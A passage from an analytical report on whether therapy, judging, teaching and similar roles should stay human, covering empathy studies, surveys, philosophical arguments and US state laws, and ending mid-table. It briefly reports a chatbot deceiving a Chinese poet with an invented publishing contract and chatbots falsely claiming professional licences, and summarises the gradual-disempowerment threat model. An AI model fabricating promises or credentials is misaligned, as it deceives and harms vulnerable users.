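In all of these label experiments, an AI wrote the replies that participants thought were human. Real people often write worse ones. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters found replies from three language models more empathic than human replies by about 0.4 standard deviations. This advantage is about as large as the penalty for the AI label, so the two might be expected to cancel out. They did in one earlier experiment, described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), where people who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by humans and by AI.

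In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between human and AI replies that were truthfully labeled. Across four studies, they chose the human reply between 57% and 62% of the time. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, knowing that they would later receive real replies to two of them. They chose a human for 58% of the situations, though about a quarter of the participants chose AI for most of their situations. Yet in every study, participants rated the AI replies they received as more empathetic than the human ones. The gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduates wrote the human replies, and about 0.2 when trained crisis responders and other people selected for their skill wrote them.

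The ratings in Wenger and colleagues' study may be biased in favor of AI, because participants saw an AI reply only when they had asked for one. They may have chosen AI mainly for problems where they didn't mind a machine answering.

A preference of around 60% is much weaker than one would expect from people who consider AI therapy repugnant. Part of the difference arises because a short note from a stranger is not therapy. None of these results measures how people would compare an AI with a counsellor who had known them for a year. Someone could also choose AI for themselves on a particular evening and still think that society should keep therapists human.

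### What people already do

Many people have already made that choice outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how they used chatbots. About half used them. Ten percent of all adults used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, which is about 27 million and 11 million people in a country of roughly 270 million adults. Twenty percent of adults used chatbots for medical advice, although CBS News found discomfort with AI diagnosis a month later.

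*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in five surveyed adults under 30 turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and a smaller share of older people. Women did so slightly more than men.

These figures also need careful interpretation. Pew asked whether people "ever" used a chatbot for these purposes, so someone who tried it once after a bad day counts the same as someone who talks to one every night. "Emotional support or advice" could also include help with an awkward message to a friend. Four in five chatbot users said they did not use one for emotional support.

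Behaviour and survey answers are both imperfect evidence of what people want. People's use of a chatbot shows only that they preferred it to whatever else was available. At two in the morning, or when no psychologist nearby has an opening, the alternative may be nobody, so someone can use a chatbot gladly and still want a human therapist. Survey answers have the opposite weakness. Respondents give up nothing by saying that machines shouldn't do childcare, but a parent who has to pay for a human carer might think differently.

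### Will the off-limits group shrink?

Friis and Riley infer that some resistance to AI rests on principle because it persists when people imagine a better AI. But their respondents considered the current and the improved AI in the same survey, so the result shows that a sentence about better performance doesn't change people's minds. Years of living with the technology might have a different effect. Moral repugnance can fade. Christian Europe, for example, once condemned lending money at interest, which is now an ordinary business.

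Familiarity with AI may make people more accepting of its use. Eriksson and colleagues found that Americans with more personal experience of AI judged its uses more acceptable. But they surveyed each person only once, so it could be that people who already approve of AI use it more.

But wider use has not made Americans fonder of AI in general. Between the summer of 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from a third to about half, although Pew changed its question slightly. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier and 37% in 2021. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but Gottfried and colleagues found that they are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%).

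But people's general concern about AI is a poor guide to their views on particular roles. A person can worry more about AI each year and still get used to asking it for comfort. The best test would be to ask new respondents Friis and Riley's questions about the same occupations every few years, with many more raters for each job.

Until someone does that, the safest guess is that the group will shrink, with therapists leaving it before clergy. Nearly half of Americans already accept some role for AI in mental health support, and millions use chatbots for something close to it. People are also about as satisfied with an AI's understanding as with a human's, and understanding and advice may be much of what they want from a counsellor. But nearly three-quarters of Americans reject even a small role for AI in religious guidance.

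## Why might a human matter if the AI does the job as well?

Wanting a human therapist or judge might be a prejudice, as wanting a male doctor once was, or there might be a good reason for it. One way to find out is to suppose that AI does the job at least as well by every measure that ignores who did the work, so that clients' symptoms improve as much, rulings are correct as often, pupils learn to read as quickly and callers get the same refunds. Competence would then be no reason to keep a human in the job. Philosophers and legal theorists have offered four other reasons: people need recognition from other people, only an equal should judge them, somebody should answer for the result, and institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them.

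### Does being understood require someone who understands?

According to Eisenberg's *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, the sociologist Allison Pugh talked with and observed more than 100 therapists, teachers, physicians, chaplains and other workers whose jobs involve close personal contact. In *The Last Human Job* (2024), Pugh calls what they have in common "connective labor", the work of seeing another person and having that person feel seen.

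Her book opens with the story of Erin Nash, an apprentice hospital chaplain, which Jacobin's *Capital Is Degrading Connective Labor* (2025) retells. A patient is terrified and enraged because doctors are about to put a breathing tube down his throat. He screams, grabs the hand Nash offers and clings to her until he is calm. A sedative might have calmed him just as well, but without the human connection he later thanked her for.

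Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, argued against robot carers in *In the hands of machines* (2006). They imagined a future in which robots dominate the care industry and younger people increasingly forget the old, which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, labels the "carebot dystopia". In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Robert Sparrow argues that the residents' happiness is the wrong test of such a future. He thinks a good life has objective elements, including respect and recognition, which a person can lack without feeling the lack. He distinguishes genuine acknowledgement of a person's worth from an imitation of it, and holds that robots cannot give the genuine kind.

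*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems at length. Over several months it also promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place in his town where he could sign it. He prepared carefully for the appointment, but the chatbot had made it all up. Better software would not have invented the contract. But even if the chatbot had offered only sound praise, the guard would have learned that his poems were good without gaining a human reader.

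Whether people need someone who truly understands them depends on why they want to be understood. Often they want advice that fits their situation, which requires an accurate picture of it. Software can form that picture, and whether it understands in some deeper sense makes no difference to the advice. But people also want to matter to whoever understands them, and that takes someone who can care about them. This fits the results of the label experiments, in which participants readily believed that an AI had understood them but not that it cared. If a later AI did care about the people it served, this argument would give no reason to prefer a human.

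A more practical weakness of the argument is that human carers often don't give recognition either. Sparrow admits this in a note and replies that when people fail to give it, others see a moral failing. That is true, but it does little for a resident whose carer has six minutes to wash her. Pugh told Eisenberg that connective labour is disintegrating under pressure from both automation and employers' drive for efficiency. A rule that requires a person to be present but doesn't address their workload would therefore fail to protect most of what Pugh and Sparrow want to protect.

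Recognition can also come from someone other than the worker. If a robot does the washing and a daughter spends her visit talking instead of cleaning, her mother may get more attention than before. *Demands of dignity* (2019), which asks how care can respond to a person's moral standing, accordingly treats robot-based, robot-assisted and teleoperated care as separate cases. Much depends on whether the hours robots save are spent keeping people company or cut from the budget. Sparrow expects cuts because of the economics of aged care, which is plausible given how care homes are staffed. But this is a forecast about budgets, and a funder could prove it wrong by paying for people to keep residents company.

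Sparrow and Sparrow propose a sensible test, a deliberative process in which older people take part. Some older people might prefer the robot for tasks such as help on the toilet, when being seen is much less welcome than it is when they are frightened.

### Judgement by an equal

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson accept that machines will eventually outperform human judges. They expect the argument that people catch a machine's errors to "wear thin", so they look for one that doesn't depend on errors. They propose that in a democracy the person who decides should be someone who could face the same kind of decision. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be a defendant next year. Knowing this gives the juror a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and it makes the verdict part of how citizens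 govern themselves. Software that reproduced every jury's verdict exactly would still not meet this condition, because it can't be a defendant.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that role reversal makes mercy possible and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

The theory fits jurors better than judges. A senior judge could legally be charged with burglary or apply for housing assistance, but either is very unlikely. It is hard to see why the legal possibility alone should matter so much to the defendant, and if the theory requires a realistic chance, many human judges don't meet that requirement.

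Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects instead that role reversal matters because it serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the point is to stop people from imposing rules they would hate to live under, it might be enough that the legislators who set the AI's rules are subject to its rulings. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would reject the premise, since they offer role reversal as a reason that holds whatever the results. The two sides then disagree about whether a relationship between citizens can matter for its own sake, and neither has an argument that should persuade the other.

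The most thorough sceptic is Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. European law already gives people some protection against solely automated decisions, and Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) asks what could justify a right to have a human decide instead. He considers accuracy, participation, dignity, mercy, the chance to give reasons, and the balance of power between the state and its citizens, and concludes that none of them supports a general right.

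On dignity, he points out that a hearing before a hurried official can be humiliating. The official is a powerful stranger who may dislike you and gets to air your flaws in public. An impersonal machine might be easier to bear. On mercy, he says that nobody is entitled to it, so it can't be the basis of a right. This is a good answer to anyone who demands mercy as a right, but it doesn't address the claim that a legal system should keep mercy possible.

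The chance to give reasons is the hardest case for Huq. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right of appeal would also attract people whom the software had correctly refused. A reviewer can't always tell them from people who were wrongly refused.

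In a hypothetical case, software refuses 2,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and so do half of the rightly refused. A human reviewer decides 80% of the appeals in each group correctly. She approves 80 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants who appealed, but also 180 of the 900 who were rightly refused. Total errors rise from 200 to 300.

That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a wrongful refusal is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful approval, the review still does more good than harm, before counting its cost. A ratio that high is easy to believe when the applicant needs housing. It is less clear for bail, where a wrongful release can end in a violent crime.

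Huq also cites real cases. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. When probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool, the predictions became less accurate. Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after residents objected, and the people who then chose where to look found far fewer.

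Huq finds some force in one objection to machine decisions, which is that statistical evidence about a person can be the same whatever that person did. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue, but he would make the same guess whatever it showed. A friend who looks at it would notice if it were another colour. A state that punishes people on evidence like the owner's guess gives them no reason to behave, because it would punish them whether or not they had done anything. So statistics may be good enough for predicting who will miss a court date but not for finding someone guilty. This is a reason to use evidence about the individual, though, and software can weigh that too.

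Huq instead wants a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and would build in due process, privacy and equality. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and expects that some people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right. He notes that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an entirely automated tool, and that people who have used it are more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute. This is encouraging for disputes over small sums, but it is weak evidence about courts because people can't leave them for a competitor.

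Huq wrote about tools that scored people on a fixed set of data, and he did not expect machines to make ethical decisions in the foreseeable future. Language models have since weakened that limit. They have also weakened one of the better reasons for having a human reviewer, because a model could now ask Catherine Taylor whether the record was hers and read her reply.

Huq sets a demanding standard of proof. He asks whether the right follows from first principles, and says that a wish for human review might be "little more than an aesthetic preference". According to Shany (2023), new human rights have won acceptance through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. By that standard, the strong feelings so many people have about human judges lend the right some support. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is closer to Huq. He concludes that the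 existing right has failed on every ground offered for it, including accuracy and dignity. He would involve people "before, after, and above the loop", so that they can shape and contest automated decisions.

### What a person who can lose her licence adds

If an AI therapist harms a client, the company that runs it can pay compensation, probably more than a human therapist could. So a person of record has to add something other than the ability to pay compensation.

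A human clinician can lose her licence, a loss that insurance doesn't cover. Suppose a safety check costs $200 per patient and saves an average of $150 per patient in damages. A company that considers only its accounts will drop the check, but the clinician has a reason to keep it. But fear of blame also leads doctors to order tests that patients don't need.

A more important difference is that a human clinician can refuse an instruction. She owes her patient professional duties that her employer can't waive, so if a manager tells her to discharge someone too early, she has a reason to say no and some legal protection if she does. If her employer replaces her with software, it loses an employee whose job included resisting such instructions.

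People also want an explanation from whoever wronged them. When the poet in Guangdong realised what had happened, he printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou. The staff could have apologised or paid him, but none of them had decided to promise him a contract, so none of them could explain why they had promised it.

However, a regulator can protect more people by acting against a product than against a person. Withdrawing approval from an AI system stops every copy at once, while striking off a doctor protects only her future patients. Naming a human as responsible also does little good if she can't do anything about the result.

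According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have an AI tool read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim for unemployment benefits. A human referee would review the recommendation, then sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spends 30 hours a week on rulings could issue ten at the old pace and 360 at the new one. She would be answerable for all 360, and it would be unfair to blame her for a mistake she had five minutes to find. Answerability is therefore a reason to keep a named person only if she has the time to form a view and the power to act on it.

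### Institutions that stop needing people

The first three arguments concern the person served, but the fourth concerns everyone, including people who never use the service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI rebels or plots.

Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff and customers. Once AI can supply the labour and the thinking, that need shrinks, and so does the pressure to keep people content. Companies and countries that hold back from replacing people lose out to competitors. People's loss of influence then compounds, because companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby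 governments that no longer depend on taxing wages. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and would count as an existential catastrophe.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Their rulers can fund the state without taxing most citizens, and many share little power. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of the economic pressure that helped create them. Norway, however, still needs its citizens for nearly all other work.

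The mechanism is plausible, and it explains how the outcome could happen without anyone choosing it. But it supports keeping people in particular jobs much less than it first appears to. Workers have leverage when their employer needs them. If software could replace an employer's therapists at no loss, clients would just use the software during a strike. Keeping people in jobs where they aren't needed doesn't restore the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

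When AI could fill a person's role, she has leverage only if the law requires her consent. If only a human judge can authorise a detention, the government needs a judge's signature however good its software is. Huq similarly describes human decisions as friction on state power. A military that needs a person to approve each drone strike will probably carry out fewer of them, and he accepts that this could justify an obligation to keep a human in the loop. He also sees value in officials who can second-guess authority. But he doubts that an individual right to a human decision would secure these benefits, because scattered people pressing their own cases can't do much about concentrated power. He is right, and this is a reason to place the requirement on the institution, where it applies whether or not anyone complains.

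### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of the main AI companies publicly argued about a version of this question. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, compared this to driving, which they said people should do far less once self-driving cars are clearly safer.

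Mills also noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to hand decisions over to AI where lives and safety were at stake. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the month.

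Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

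The two sides are closer than they sounded. All these companies sell software that does more and more work unaided, and their leaders all say that people should remain in charge of society. Amodei's complaint about slogans is fair, since "human control" leaves open which decisions a human should make.

His distinction between completing a task and governing works for a car or a cancer drug, but it breaks down in public institutions, where a benefits referee who rules on a claim is doing both. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could hand over governance through a long series of sensible decisions about tasks. Amodei leaves some room for this concern. He says it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption, or to stop AI from developing more powerful systems too autonomously. Dean Ball, who works on these questions at OpenAI, introduced his team's blog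 with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers", or written limits, could hold back power. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) is about how a free society should restructure itself to preserve individual rights and agency, which is a better question than who is for or against free will.

### A therapist, a judge, a teacher and a call-centre agent

For therapists, recognition is the strongest of these arguments, though its strength depends on why the client came. Someone learning breathing exercises for panic attacks may just want a method that works, while someone whose husband has died may want another person to know about it. Adults can usually tell which they want, so the argument supports keeping human therapists available, with caseloads small enough for them to be attentive, and telling clients plainly when they are talking to software. It doesn't support banning the software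 for people who prefer it. Detaining a patient against her will is different because the doctor is using the state's power over someone who has not agreed, much as a judge does.

The case for a human judge or jury rests on role reversal and on the power to refuse the government, and both matter most when the state wants to punish someone or lock them up. Care and answerability are weaker reasons. Few defendants need a judge to care about them, and many legal systems protect judges from lawsuits over their rulings and make them hard to remove. Judges answer for their work mainly by publishing reasons that a higher court can reject, and an AI could do that too. Decisions to punish people or lock them up should be reserved roles, which defendants can't sign away, though a dispute over a parking fine doesn't need this protection. If defendants could waive the human, prosecutors could offer them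 a faster hearing in return, and the check on the government would gradually disappear.

Being able to choose a human suits a therapist's clients but is not much use to a seven-year-old. She can't judge what she is missing, and she may well prefer an AI tutor if it is patient and funny. Primary school is also where many children first learn that they matter to adults outside their family, so recognition counts for at least as much there as in therapy. This supports a minimum amount of adult time per child, which a school could provide while software taught arithmetic and marked homework. An adult on site must also be responsible for the children's safety. If one company's tutor taught every child in a country, that company could influence what a whole generation believed, whereas several hundred thousand teachers would be much harder to influence at once. That is a reason to let teachers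 and schools choose what children learn, which a staffing ratio alone wouldn't secure.

The case for keeping a human is weakest for the call-centre agent. Pugh might disagree, since she values even small encounters. In UVA Today's *Is Automation Making Your Life Worse?*, she discusses what people gain from talking to a hairdresser and whether to skip the self-checkout line. Some callers are lonely and would miss the chat. But most people who ring about a double charge want their money back, and the company can be liable for that without a named human. Nobody is judging these callers. The agent has a strong interest in her income, but a government could protect that without making callers wait for her. Callers often can't reach anyone with the authority to waive a charge, and a company can withhold that authority from its human agents as easily as from its software.

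## Can the law reserve a role for humans?

Governments reserved work for certain people long before AI could do any of it. In most countries, nobody may prescribe controlled drugs or represent a client in court without a licence, however skilled they are. Older statutes seldom specified that the licence holder had to be human, because only humans could do the work. Since 2025, several American states have begun to make this requirement explicit.

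A statute that creates a reserved role has to define the reserved act and name the people who may perform it. If those people may use AI, it also has to specify which kinds of support are acceptable. Many statutes also protect a title, so that a company breaks the law by calling its product a psychologist, regardless of what the product does. Exemptions keep the statute from covering people legislators didn't mean to regulate, but a badly drafted exemption or definition can make the rest of the statute ineffective. Penalties and an enforcer give companies a reason to obey.

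### How Illinois reserved therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, has nearly all of these parts. The reserved act is therapy, which the law defines broadly as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. No person or company may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts them.

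The Act then bars the professional from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. She may also use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping notes, tracking a client's progress and finding referrals. If the software records or transcribes a session, she must first inform the client in writing and get their consent. So a clinic in Illinois can buy the note-taking software described earlier, as long as its therapists get consent and take responsibility for the notes.

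The ban on therapeutic conversation is the most demanding of these rules. A therapist who let a chatbot talk to her clients between sessions would break it even if she read every transcript the next morning. The rule on treatment plans requires only that a human check them, while this one reserves the conversation itself for humans.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help and educational material that does not claim to offer therapy. Without these exemptions, a priest, a recovering alcoholic who runs a support group and the publisher of a book on grief might all need a licence. A chatbot company would most want to use the exemption for self-help and educational material.

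The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act and can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. How much this deters companies depends on what the department counts as one violation. Slingshot AI, the maker of the counselling chatbot Ash, had raised $93 million, and a single $10,000 fine would be about 0.01% of that. If each conversation counted as a violation, a thousand conversations could bring fines of up to $10 million.

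### Nevada and Utah

Nevada's AB 406, which took effect in July 2025, focuses more on what companies claim. AI providers may not state or imply that their systems can deliver professional mental health care, or program a system to present itself as a therapist. They also may not offer a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Licensed clinicians may use AI for administrative work but not to treat patients directly, and public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of their counsellors and psychologists. AI providers face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation.

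Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, reserves no role for humans. Companies may sell mental health chatbots if they tell users that they are talking to AI, keep users' health information private and restrict advertising during the conversation. A company that files a safety policy with the state and involves licensed therapists in developing its chatbot gains a defence against some claims. The fines are also much lower, at up to $2,500 per violation.

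Utah's approach suits adults who know what they want, because they learn what they are talking to and can choose for themselves. But it doesn't ensure that a human therapist is available instead. Neither does Illinois's ban on AI therapy, which creates no appointments with human therapists. The harm this does to patients is a question for later.

### California's natural persons

California went furthest in 2026, with measures covering schools, universities, clinics, law firms and public meetings. The measures are worded quite differently, and the headlines understated how much that matters.

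Governor Gavin Newsom signed the schools law, AB 2148, on 30 June 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), adds one section to the state's Education Code, which defines both a public school employee and "a contractor performing services in a public school" as a natural person. The employees listed include teachers, principals, counsellors and school nurses. According to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026), an earlier version would also have stopped schools from requiring staff to use education technology, but legislators cut such restrictions because they worried about how they would work in practice.

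*AB 2148* (2026), the Senate Education Committee's analysis of the bill, gives its purpose as affirming that pupils deal with human beings when they deal with school personnel. The bill's text falls short of that because it settles who can count as an employee but not how many employees a school needs or what they must do. A district could buy tutoring software, put one teacher in charge of 60 pupils wearing headphones, and still employ only natural persons. Guaranteeing each child a minimum of adult time, which seems to be what young children most need, would take a separate rule on staffing.

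SB 928, which became law on 27 August, does something similar for the California State University. It requires the instructor of record for a course to be a person who meets the university trustees' requirements for faculty (CalMatters, *SB 928*, 2026). This guarantees students a qualified human who is responsible for the course, but does not by itself ensure that this person teaches it. One professor could in principle be the instructor of record for 20 sections that software delivers.

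### California's clinicians and lawyers

The health care law, AB 1979, is tied more closely to the work itself. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a health facility, clinic or doctor's office may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that by law requires a licence. Existing licensing statutes define which functions are reserved, so legislators did not have to list them again. If prescribing requires a licence, a clinic cannot let AI do it independently. A California clinic that renewed prescriptions as Legion does in Utah would probably break the law once physicians stopped reviewing each case in advance.

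AB 1979 also bars these providers from using AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. This is a shrewd addition, because without it a clinic could replace a nurse with an untrained assistant who followed an AI's instructions through an earpiece, like the technician who uses the Aviation Maintenance Automator. A human would still be in the room, but without the skill that the licence certifies.

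However, the law applies to providers of care, and a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public may not be one. AB 1979 does less for such companies, bringing businesses that offer "health care chatbots" under the state's medical confidentiality law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

On 30 September the governor signed SB 574, which limits what lawyers and arbitrators may delegate to generative AI. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Attorneys may use AI for assistance, but they must take reasonable steps to verify what it produces, correct its errors and disclose its use in documents submitted to a court. A responsible attorney must personally verify every citation in a court filing. Arbitrators, private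 judges whom the parties to a dispute agree on, may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys* (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association already offers.

The reach of the ban on delegation largely depends on what delegating means. A press release from the Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes it as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. The word "fully" is not in the statute, but if the ban is read that way, a lawyer who changed a few sentences of an AI's brief would comply. In its commentary *SB 574 Advances*, another law firm, Farella Braun + Martel, expected the ban to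 do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. The narrower duty to verify citations may well change more behaviour, because a lawyer who skips it can be caught.

The same press release announced a law under which public comments at local government meetings must come from real people. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, summarises what appears to be an earlier version of the bill, under which terms such as "member of the public" in several open-government laws would cover natural persons and legally recognised entities but exclude AI systems. Reserving this unpaid role for humans protects officials from a flood of automated comments and keeps participation for those who have to live with the decision. But it doesn't stop a resident from reading out three minutes of text from a chatbot, so it can't ensure that a person did the thinking behind a comment.

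### Why the governor vetoed the therapy bill

California also came close to reserving therapy for humans. SB 903, which had the same title as the Illinois Act, passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, the same day he signed the laws for clinicians and lawyers.

The final version, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), was more permissive than the Illinois Act in some ways. It listed 18 kinds of professional who could supervise AI, including trainees and social work interns. AI could make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or detect emotions if one of these people reviewed and approved what it did. It could also talk with clients therapeutically without that review if the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it for the purpose and it met federal privacy rules. The FDA has not yet authorised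 any such chatbot, but the clause shows that the drafters valued human involvement as a safeguard rather than for its own sake, because they let a regulator's finding that the software was safe and effective replace it.

The bill was stricter about deciding who needs care. It allowed AI to give someone a standard questionnaire, add up the score and pass it to a professional. Without a professional's approval, AI could not use the score to judge how urgent the case was or what kind of care the person needed.

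Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, summarises Governor Newsom's veto message. Newsom thought the bill's restrictions were too broad, and mentioned the requirement for professionals to directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement without all of the bill's requirements.

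He had a point about the time approvals would take. If a clinic screens 500 people a week and a professional spends three minutes approving each result, the approvals take 25 hours, enough for 30 therapy sessions of 50 minutes. But a screening mistake can leave a suicidal person on a waiting list. A narrower bill could let software offer anyone an appointment and require a professional's approval only before it turns someone away or makes them wait. Most of the routine work would then need no approval, and a professional would still review the decisions where an error could be dangerous.

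### Chatbots that never call themselves therapy

About one in ten American adults uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and many of them use general assistants that aren't marketed as therapy. A law that regulates therapy services mostly doesn't cover these products. They usually suggest professional help when a user seems unwell, and their makers can argue that the products offer information or self-help, which the Illinois Act exempts.

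The companies most exposed are therefore those that built a product for mental health and were open about it. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash got a message urging them to write to their legislators. According to the message, the state had banned apps like Ash but left alone the unregulated chatbots it had meant to regulate. Slingshot, which makes Ash, has an obvious interest in this argument, but the risk is real. If a user in Illinois switched from Ash, whose clinicians review flagged users, to a general chatbot, the law might have reduced the little human oversight she had.

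Protected titles help with a different problem, which is that some chatbots claim to be licensed. A California statute from 2025, AB 489, already forbids AI companies to use terms that falsely imply a health care licence. *SB 903* (2026), a bill analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, noted that chatbots claiming to be doctors and psychologists remained a concern despite recent legislation. A ban on false titles is easy to justify and fairly easy to apply, since a screenshot can prove a breach. But a company can comply by deleting a word. The Associated Press found that Earkick, another app, had stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and started calling it a chatbot for self-care.

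Several of the other laws also depend on the seller's intentions or marketing. Nevada's ban on offering AI care covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide it, which a general chatbot is not. AB 1979's confidentiality rule covers chatbots "marketed as facilitating or supporting health services". Utah has the best wording of this kind. Its definition of a mental health chatbot includes one that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, whatever the company calls it. That would cover an app whose name and logo suggest therapy, even if its terms and conditions include a disclaimer. It might still miss a general assistant that people also use for help with panic attacks.

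A law can cover that assistant only if it regulates what the software does. Nevada's phrase about conduct that would be professional care "if provided by a natural person" is a good start, provided the words "specifically programmed" are removed. The rule also has to allow ordinary kindness, since nobody needs a licence to comfort a friend. It could forbid an AI system to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, while allowing sympathy, general information and suggestions to see a professional. SB 903 expressly protected such suggestions.

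Even this would be hard to enforce. A user can ask for a twelve-week programme of exercises for her depression without using any clinical term, and the developer would have to train its model to recognise the request. This is feasible, since developers already train models to refuse other requests, but the model would sometimes refuse permitted requests and answer prohibited ones. I think the function-based rule is still right for diagnosis and treatment, and that duties of care are more realistic than a reserved role for everything short of them.

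California has chosen duties of this sort for children. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, covers companion chatbots whether or not anyone calls them therapeutic. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) reports that operators must assess the risks to child users and submit to independent safety audits, and that the law sets default limits on how long a child can chat. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). These duties may well make the chatbots safer, but they don't keep a human in any role.

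### A human who signs while AI does the work

The opposite weakness arises when a company does hire the licensed professional. Suppose an online clinic's AI holds a weekly 50-minute session with each of 400 clients. A psychologist spends one minute on each session's summary and clicks "approve", which takes her under seven hours a week. She is the person of record for all 400 clients but may never have spoken to any of them.

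Whether this is lawful depends on a few words. Here are five wordings from the Illinois and California measures, each applied to the clinic on its own:

| Wording | Where it comes from | Would the clinic comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A professional is "responsible for the care" | SB 903 as introduced | Probably, since she has accepted responsibility |
| She "retains the ability to exercise" independent judgement | AB 1979, final text | Probably, if she is free to reject a summary |
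| She "exercises" independent judgement when approving | AB 1979, April draft | Only if she forms a view of her own in that minute |
| She has "personally verified" the material | SB 574, on legal citations | Only if she checks each summary against the session |
| A professional conducts the therapy | Illinois | No, because the AI held the sessions |

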